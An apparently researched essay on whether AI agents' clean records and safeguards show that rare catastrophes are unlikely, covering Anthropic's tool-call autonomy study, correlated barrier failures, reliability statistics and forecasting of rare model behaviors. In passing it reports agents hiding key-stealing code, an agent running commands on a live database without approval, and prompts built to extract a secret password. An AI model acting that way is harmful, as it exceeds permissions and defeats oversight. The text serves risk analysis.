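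Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know early enough for a prediction to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organizations adopt complex AI slowly where safety matters, but it also shows that a faulty system can pass its tests and reach patients.

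An AI agent that succeeds at a task once may fail even when given the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. Many also did worse after the rewording, though most coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding.

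Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Some results favor the skeptics. Recent models broke safety rules much less often and judged their own chances of success more accurately. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may be more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work, and demand more of agents that act alone. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works unsupervised. In their announcement of the work, *New Paper*, the researchers put the accuracy needed for high-stakes work without supervision at 99.9% to 99.999%,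 and doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Even at those levels, an agent would fail between 10 and 1,000 times in a million tasks.

These standards would make protection rise with the stakes. They are recommendations, though, and the skeptics' argument depends on what organizations actually do.

### The least cautious adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 ways organizations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, and predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

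But *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may hold many meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

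These figures are good evidence that AI can spread quickly in work with serious consequences, but weaker evidence that severe errors escape correction. One of the group's members, a doctor, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking whether the AI sees any problems. A doctor who does this still makes the decision, and may catch more errors by asking. But when staff adopt AI informally, the hospital has no chance to test it, limit its access or record its mistakes.

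A few careless users can account for most of the danger. Suppose 100 organizations each make 1,000 dangerous errors. If 99 of them correct 99.9% of their errors and the last corrects only half, the 99 careful organizations leave a total of 99 errors uncorrected, while the careless one leaves 500. The careless organization is responsible for 83% of the uncorrected errors, even though the 100 organizations together correct 99.4%.

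The skeptics can reply that careless organizations rarely get to do the most dangerous work. For example, nobody can open a nuclear power station without a license. That reply is strong only where a license or scarce equipment controls access, not where anyone with a laptop can start. The AI Futures Project thinks the most important adopters will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave armed forces out of their analysis.

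The two sides later found a good deal of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written jointly with members of the AI Futures Project. Both accept that an AI system with good average results could, at its worst, do much worse than any person would. They also think it possible that AI will still be unsuitable in 2029 for settings that need very high assurance. The AI Futures members expect developers to fix these flaws within about ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

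Both sides also say that people should not give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making. If everyone followed this advice, the skeptics' case would be much stronger. But since both sides see a need to give it, neither seems to assume that everyone will follow it.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified the scope of their argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after their essay. They explained that slow adoption by organizations limits AI's effects on jobs but does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. Slow adoption doesn't protect against some honest mistakes either. For example, the developer who let Claude run commands on a live personal database without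 approval did not need an organization's permission.

In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called for a broad range of defenses and described resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as "the most neglected component today". They still expect human organizations to slow AI's effects, but by their own account, one of the main protections they recommend is not yet in place.

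### Anthropic's study of 998,481 actions

Most of this debate relies on examples, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context.

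| What Claude found | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible action | 0.8% |

These figures are reassuring about typical actions but less informative about dangerous ones, because they don't show which actions had the safeguards. In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the 20% without a visible safeguard is about 200,000 actions. Anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 could be among those 200,000. The skeptics claim that almost none are, but the three percentages are consistent with that claim being true or false.

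The figures for human involvement are also uncertain. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

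Human involvement can also provide very little protection. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organization can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge the AI. For example, a tool call counts as having human involvement even if a tired employee approves it without reading it.

#### Complexity and stakes

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. This doesn't necessarily contradict the skeptics, because a complex task isn't always a dangerous one. A one-line change to a hospital's dosing software could kill someone, while a badly written compiler on a student's laptop may do no harm.

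Anthropic offers two explanations for the drop. Approving every step is harder when a task has many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Neither explanation involves people caring less about dangerous work. The finding still matters if the most dangerous future uses, such as original research, are also complex. People would then have to overcome the practical difficulty of supervising long tasks to protect themselves where the danger is greatest.

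In data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that many experienced users are still watching and have changed how they supervise.

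This change makes sense for most programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit, but it is riskier for irreversible actions. Requiring approval can prevent an action, while an interruption comes after the agent has started. Kasneci and Kasneci call growing overreliance on AI "calibration debt" and warn that people may first discover it in a case with serious consequences, because routine work gives them no reason to look for it.

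The agent also provides some protection by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent also has no reason to ask about a danger it hasn't recognized.

#### Risky and autonomous actions

A second part of the study comes closer to testing the skeptics' claim. Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores within each group of similar actions. The region where both averages were high was "sparsely populated but not empty".

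Some of the examples fit the skeptics' view. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and only 2.9 for autonomy, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 and 3.2. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. But the riskiest group in the published examples, in which agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary-looking software, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many of these cases were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

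Few actions would be both risky and highly autonomous even if people took no extra care, because most of what agents do is low-risk. Suppose that out of 10,000 actions, 2% are risky and 30% are highly autonomous. If people ignored risk when deciding how much freedom to give an agent, 30% of the 200 risky actions would be highly autonomous. That is 60 actions, or 0.6% of the total.

A better test is to compare the share of risky actions that are highly autonomous with the share of safe actions that are. If the shares were 5% for risky actions and 30% for safe ones, people would be giving agents less autonomy where the danger was greater. If both shares were about 30%, they would not. Actions that are both risky and highly autonomous could be rare in either case.

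Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls in Anthropic's data, and no other field came close. If agents rarely work in dangerous settings, their record reflects what people have asked them to do so far. Anthropic expects agents to spread into higher-stakes work, and expects high risk and high autonomy to occur together more often. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, so they predate many of the agents now in use.

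This method is most likely to miss rare dangerous uses. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any group of actions that involves too few customers, so something that only two laboratories do would not appear. Averaging over a group can also hide one very dangerous action among many harmless ones. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier", meaning the uses with the most risk and autonomy.

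### Several barriers failing together

A skeptic can accept that every protection has gaps and still expect catastrophes to be extremely rare, because a single failure seldom causes one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that financial controls, safety regulations and other checks on important decisions already provide "multiple layers of protection". Their point is about misaligned AI, but it applies at least as well to honest mistakes, because an AI that makes one isn't trying to get around the checks.

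The arithmetic is simple if the barriers are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. If each of n barriers misses a dangerous error with probability p, then:

Chance that all n barriers fail = p^n

If each barrier misses 10% of errors, two together miss 1% and four miss 0.01%, so four mediocre barriers can do better than one excellent barrier.

Now suppose that in 1% of cases, a shared cause, such as a stolen password or a power cut, disables every barrier at once. In the other 99%, each barrier fails independently about 9.1% of the time. Each barrier still misses 10% of errors overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

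| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With four barriers, the shared cause makes complete failure about 100 times as likely. Adding more barriers of the same kind would hardly help, because the chance of complete failure cannot fall below 1%.

Barriers can also fail together without any shared breakdown, because some errors are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and each barrier misses 1% of these, while 10% are hard and each barrier misses 91% of those. A single barrier again misses 10% of errors overall. But four barriers together miss 6.9%, nearly 700 times as many as they would if their misses were independent.

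This happens because the first barrier selects for hard errors. It stops almost all the easy ones, so 91% of the errors that reach the second barrier are hard. The second barrier misses 10% of all errors when tested alone, but 83% of those that get past the first. Using its average performance to predict how well it works as a backup is the same mistake as using an average correction rate to predict disasters.

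There are several reasons to expect such overlap in AI systems. Different models tend to make similar errors, so an AI reviewer may miss what the agent missed. An error in the agent's summary of its work may mislead a person who reads only that summary. Kasneci and Kasneci add that some failures, such as overreliance, weaken the checks that should have caught them.

PocketOS's ordinary backups added little protection because they seemed to vanish with the live database. The hosting company's offsite copies saved the data because they did not depend on the same access token.

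The skeptics' argument is therefore strongest where barriers work in different ways. An agent's limited permissions, a delay before its actions take effect and an offline backup are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so the chance that all three fail may be close to the figure calculated by assuming independence. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching such barriers to the danger. Agents could take low-risk actions alone, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and need a separate channel of verification for high-risk ones. This depends on classifying each action correctly, because an organization that mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one removes several barriers at once.

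The same ignorance can defeat several barriers in scientific research. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a known pathogen, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor this kind of screening as a defense against deliberate misuse. It could also stop some honest mistakes. But if nobody knows that a new organism is dangerous, the AI system that designs it, the scientists who check the design and the company that screens the order could all miss the danger. A sealed laboratory could still contain the organism, but only if the scientists used one for work they believed to be harmless.

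## What a good record can show about rare disasters

AI agents have completed an enormous number of tasks without causing a catastrophe. That record is evidence of safety, but it is much weaker evidence about very rare events than it seems.

### The rule of three

As with irreversible losses, n independent trials that each have a chance q of ending in disaster are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high q could be before a clean record became implausible, meaning only 5% likely:

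(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is called the 95% upper bound. After a million clean trials, the bound is 3 in a million. A disaster rate that high would still mean about 30 disasters in the next ten million trials.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But a clean record is weak evidence against rates somewhat below the bound. At a rate of 0.7 in a million, a million trials would pass without a disaster about half the time, and the next ten million would average about seven disasters.

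In the earlier example of irreversible catastrophes, people took 1,000 dangerous actions a year. Fifty years without a catastrophe would cover 50,000 actions, so the upper bound on the risk would be 6 in 100,000 per action, or about 6% a year. Counting years instead of actions gives the same yearly bound, because 3/50 is also 6%. More actions over the same fifty years would lower the bound per action, but would not change the yearly bound if people kept acting at that pace.

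The rule also assumes that future trials resemble past ones, that the trials are independent, and that somebody would have noticed a disaster. If 1,000 customers each run one task 1,000 times, the record contains a million trials but may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. A three-year record therefore comes largely from agents that did much shorter tasks than today's agents do.

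### Why testing cannot certify very safe software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even with equipment that just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude from software that had never failed. They imagined a tester with no prior opinion about how often it would fail. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is:

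t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, a 9% chance of another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million. The tester would need to see a billion clean hours, which takes about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

Fixing the faults that testing finds brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini described a command and control system whose testers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would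 reveal.

The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also looked at six experimental programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that needed removing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

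AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. A million copies would complete Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether testers could trust the test setup and tell a failure from a success. They also said they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. For an agent in a hospital or a laboratory, a billion simulated hours would establish little if the simulation left out the people and materials that make the work dangerous.

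#### Adding other evidence

Testers usually start with some opinion about a system's safety, and very strong reasons to expect safety can make up for a short record. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but has time to test it for only a thousand. The tester would essentially need to have that confidence before testing began.

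Such a belief is easier to justify for a simple device than for a neural network. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore recommends pairing the machine-learning system with a conventional safety subsystem that can prevent accidents on its own. Engineers can verify this subsystem rigorously, which provides part of the missing confidence.

Developers can also build a record in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that starts with a small deployment to limit the risk, then supports gradually stronger predictions as safe operation accumulates. Gradual rollouts like this suit cars better than systems whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

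A safety record from one setting is weaker evidence in another. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an autonomous vehicle has completed 200 test scenarios in a new environment without failing, which supports 84.4% confidence in its safety. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old environment raises the figure to only 89.9%, by which point it is leveling off. The maximum depends on the analysts' starting assumptions, including how closely they think safety in one setting is tied to safety in the other.

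### Kinds of failure that testing has not revealed

A developer can often fix a failure that appears in testing, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind may matter more than the overall failure rate. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species they haven't recorded. A classic estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 sightings are of such species, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 5%.

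*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to AI failures. A developer who checks the results after every test and stops when they look good can easily be misled by luck. The paper's method calculates an upper bound that holds, at a chosen confidence level, no matter when the developer stops.

The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds with help from an AI judge. At the start, a session had about a 15% chance of containing a new kind of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. The categories were narrow, so many of the "new" failures were probably minor variations on old ones, but new kinds were still appearing after thousands of sessions.

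Li and colleagues point out that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. They add that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if that harm is unbounded. An event too rare to appear in any feasible test could still be bad enough to outweigh everything in the test.

### When one event dominates the average

People's heights have a light tail. Adding the tallest person alive to a sample of 1,000 people would barely change the average. Financial losses can be heavy-tailed, in which case one extreme loss can outweigh a thousand others combined.

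In an invented example, the chance that an incident costs at least x dollars is 1,000/x, so every incident costs at least $1,000, and incidents that cost at least ten times as much are a tenth as likely. Each row of the table then contributes the same amount to the average loss, because losses become rarer in exact proportion to their size.

| Size of loss | Share of incidents | Contribution to the average loss |
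|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 90% | $2,300 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9% | $2,300 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 0.9% | $2,300 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 0.09% | $2,300 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.009% | $2,300 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.0009% | $2,300 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.00009% | $2,300 |

An insurer with a record of 1,000 incidents would have about a 90% chance of seeing no loss of $10 million or more. In that case, the record would contain nothing from the table's bottom three rows, which account for three-sevenths of the average loss. The insurer's average might look stable for years, because nearly every new incident would be small. A single $1 billion loss would then raise it from several thousand dollars to about $1 million. The insurer could not see this risk in the usual margin of error either, because it calculates that margin from the same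 incidents.

Nobody knows whether losses from AI mistakes follow a pattern like this. They might, partly because a large loss can cause others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a worst case in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage but erases several trillion dollars of economic output, in part because insurers suddenly withdraw their coverage.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

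If the average is a poor guide to the extremes, an analyst can study the extremes instead. Engineers do this with extreme value theory when they estimate how high a flood wall should be from records that cover less time than the wall has to last.

The theory rests on a result about maximums. Suppose someone repeatedly draws n independent observations and records the largest. For a wide range of starting distributions, the distribution of these maximums approaches one of three shapes as n grows. The Gumbel shape arises when extreme values become rarer roughly exponentially, as with the bell curve. The Fréchet shape arises from heavy tails like the one in the table. The Weibull shape arises when observations cannot exceed a fixed limit.

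The Gumbel case makes forecasting simple. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of observations above a level x is close to a straight line:

log(share above x) ≈ a·x + b

If level plotted against the logarithm of rarity forms a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the level by about the same amount. For example, if 1 in 100 observations exceeds 3 and 1 in 1,000 exceeds 4, then about 1 in 100,000 should exceed 6, even if nobody has ever seen a 6. The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, which the data alone cannot guarantee.

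### Forecasting a model's most dangerous response

In February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues, an Anthropic-led team, applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to use a small test to predict what would happen when a model received far more queries.

An ordinary test records only whether each response was bad, so a clean test provides little more than the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability p that each query would produce the unwanted behavior. A model may refuse a query almost every time and still have a small chance of answering it, and this chance shows how close the query came to causing a failure.

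They converted each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query, and the double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise be bunched near zero. The researchers took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, they extended the line to find the score that one query in 100,000 should reach, then converted that score back into a probability.

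Suppose that 1 query in 100 scores at least −2.5 and 1 in 1,000 scores at least −2.0. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 1,600, so someone who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures. But the line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, so 1 query in 100,000 should score at least −1.0, which is a failure probability of 6.6%, about 100 times the highest in the test.

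#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer, and compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

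For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test. That method uses more data, but most of it comes from ordinary queries, which may have little connection with the riskiest ones.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Curve fitted to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| How often it underestimated the riskiest query | 34% | 72% |
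| Average error for how often queries pass a danger threshold | 0.8 orders of magnitude | 3.7 |

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The curve fitted to all the scores underestimated more than twice as often, and its underestimates tended to be larger. This is good evidence that typical cases can mislead us about the worst ones, even when all the cases come from the same source.

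The better method's forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Its forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Using only ten scores also makes a forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

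Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment queries come from the same source as test queries and differ only in number. They extrapolated at most a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. They also studied misuse and unwanted behaviors, such as choosing power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, not honest mistakes. Their scores measure how likely a behavior is, but not how much harm it would do. Applying the method to mistakes would require a score for how close an agent came to making one, and a separate estimate of the damage.

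#### Making rare failures common enough to count

Some researchers avoid extrapolation by deliberately producing the rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model to give harmful answers more often, then corrects the count for how much more likely the alteration made each answer. The paper estimates probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 responses from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful answers.

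In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. If 1 response in 10 passes a mild threshold, 1 in 10 of those passes a stricter one, and 1 in 10 of those passes the final one, the chance of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. Each step is common enough to measure. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, sometimes with as few as 200 tests. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behavior would occur in real use.

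These methods require someone to define the failure in advance and measure how close a response comes to it. That is easy for a response's length and possible for deleted files, but much harder when an AI system helps design a dangerous organism that everyone believes is harmless. Deliberately producing severe failures can also be dangerous.

### Training a model to be predictable

Jones and colleagues' method can fail badly on ordinary data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026) tested it on toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The score was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the highest risk.

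The paper explains several ways a forecast can go wrong. Some error is due to luck, because the highest scores in any small test are partly random. The forecast also tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line assumes, and too high if it is lighter. It can be much too low if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test happened to lack. For example, if 1 prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100.

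A better forecasting formula cannot help if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals nothing about its behavior on rare ones. If two models differ only on a rare input and the test omits that input, any formula will make the same forecast for both, and at least one forecast will be wrong. The paper therefore proposes changing the model so that its common behavior helps predict its rare behavior.

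In each round of training, the researchers randomly divided a set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They used the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, measured the error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved greatly, but the highest chance of a failure rose from 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

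The researchers tried this in two toy settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model each reduced it by less than a factor of six. This training lowered the highest chance of a leak about as much as ordinary safety training did.

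The failure in the other setting is closer to an honest mistake. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new training had an advantage only when the researchers also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and the other's to 26.

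These results show that developers can sometimes make rare failures easier to predict, but the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The training sets also included the rare kinds of input that later appeared in deployment, and such training offers no assurance about kinds that nobody thought to include. Even a slight difference between test and deployment can matter at a large enough scale. The paper proves that two sources of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

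### Records that only survivors can keep

A clean record has a further problem when the disaster in question would kill everyone. Nobody would survive to look back on it, so everyone who examines the record finds it clean. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this can make people underestimate dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

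Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that observers exist today if it did. Among worlds that have observers today, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P), and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 1,000 worlds, the catastrophe strikes 500, and 50 of those still have observers. The 500 worlds that escaped have observers too. So only 50 of the 550 worlds with observers, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their records, although the true chance was 50%. If Q is zero, every observer finds a record with no catastrophe, whether P was 1% or 99%.

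Some philosophers argue that people can learn about a risk from having survived it. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people are more likely to be alive in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so their survival may be some evidence that their world is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

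For some dangers, researchers can also correct for the missing observers. Astronomers can estimate the rate of large impacts from craters on the Moon, which would be there no matter how lucky Earth had been, but nobody has a comparable record of how other civilizations fared with AI.

The effect is also much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If the chance of a catastrophe (P) is 50% and the chance that observers survive it (Q) is 90%, about 47% of the worlds with observers have the catastrophe in their records, which is close to the true 50%. A disaster that affected a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of one from the record is evidence that such disasters are rare.

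For AI agents, the short record is a bigger limitation than missing observers, because agents have been in wide use for only a few years. After three years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance of one is still 63%. This comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), because the rule of three is too rough an approximation for so few years. Most people think the risk is far lower than 63%, so they must be relying mainly on other evidence, such as what agents can access and how well people have protected it.

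## Whether small errors foretold disasters in older industries

Several older industries have recorded both small errors and disasters for decades. If the two rose and fell together there, a drop in minor AI mistakes would be good evidence that catastrophes are becoming less likely too. The results differ by industry, mostly because the industries counted different kinds of small error.

### Heinrich's triangle

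The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the insurance company Travelers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich reported that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom would reduce serious ones in proportion.

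Critics have questioned the ratios and say the triangle encourages companies to focus on minor injuries. Heinrich also relied on reports by supervisors, who generally blamed the worker without investigating further.

Even an accurate ratio would not justify the managers' conclusion. It describes how many accidents of each severity happened in the past, and it will stay the same only if minor and major accidents have the same causes. Let A be the number of minor accidents from causes that can also produce a disaster, and B the number from causes that cannot. Let r be the number of disasters per accident of type A, and E the number of disasters that have no minor version at all. Then:

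Minor accidents = A + B

Expected disasters = r × A + E

Suppose a chemical plant has 900 falls and 100 small leaks a year. There is one explosion for every 1,000 leaks, falls never cause explosions, and E is zero.

| | Falls (B) | Leaks (A) | All minor accidents | Expected explosions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Half as many falls | 450 | 100 | 550 | 0.1 |
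| Half as many falls, twice as many leaks | 450 | 200 | 650 | 0.2 |
| Half as many leaks | 900 | 50 | 950 | 0.05 |

In the third row, minor accidents have fallen by 35% but the danger has doubled. In the last row, they have fallen by only 5% and the danger has halved. A manager who saw only the total would prefer the plant in the third row, even though it is more dangerous.

### Texas City

An accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, resembled the case in the third row. On March 23, 2005, workers starting up a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid was 158 feet deep, but a faulty gauge showed less than nine. About 7,600 gallons poured out of a drum open to the air, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapor. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated.

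BP then set up an outside panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge its "process safety", meaning how well it prevented leaks, fires and explosions. Injury rates had fallen significantly, which gave BP "a false sense of confidence". But BP had reduced them mainly by addressing falls, vehicle accidents and similar hazards, while process safety continued to deteriorate.

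Nancy Leveson, an engineer who served on the panel, later described system safety and workplace safety as "almost totally different fields" (Leveson 2020, *Safety III*). BP's reports also combined results from different refineries, so nobody could identify a bad refinery from the totals that reached the head of the refining business.

The refinery did have small accidents of the relevant kind. The Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier releases of flammable vapor from the same drum, of which BP had investigated three. Liquid levels and pressures had run high in almost every startup of the unit since 2000, and BP had investigated none of those startups. In 2004 the refinery had a $30 million fire and two other accidents that killed three people. A safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

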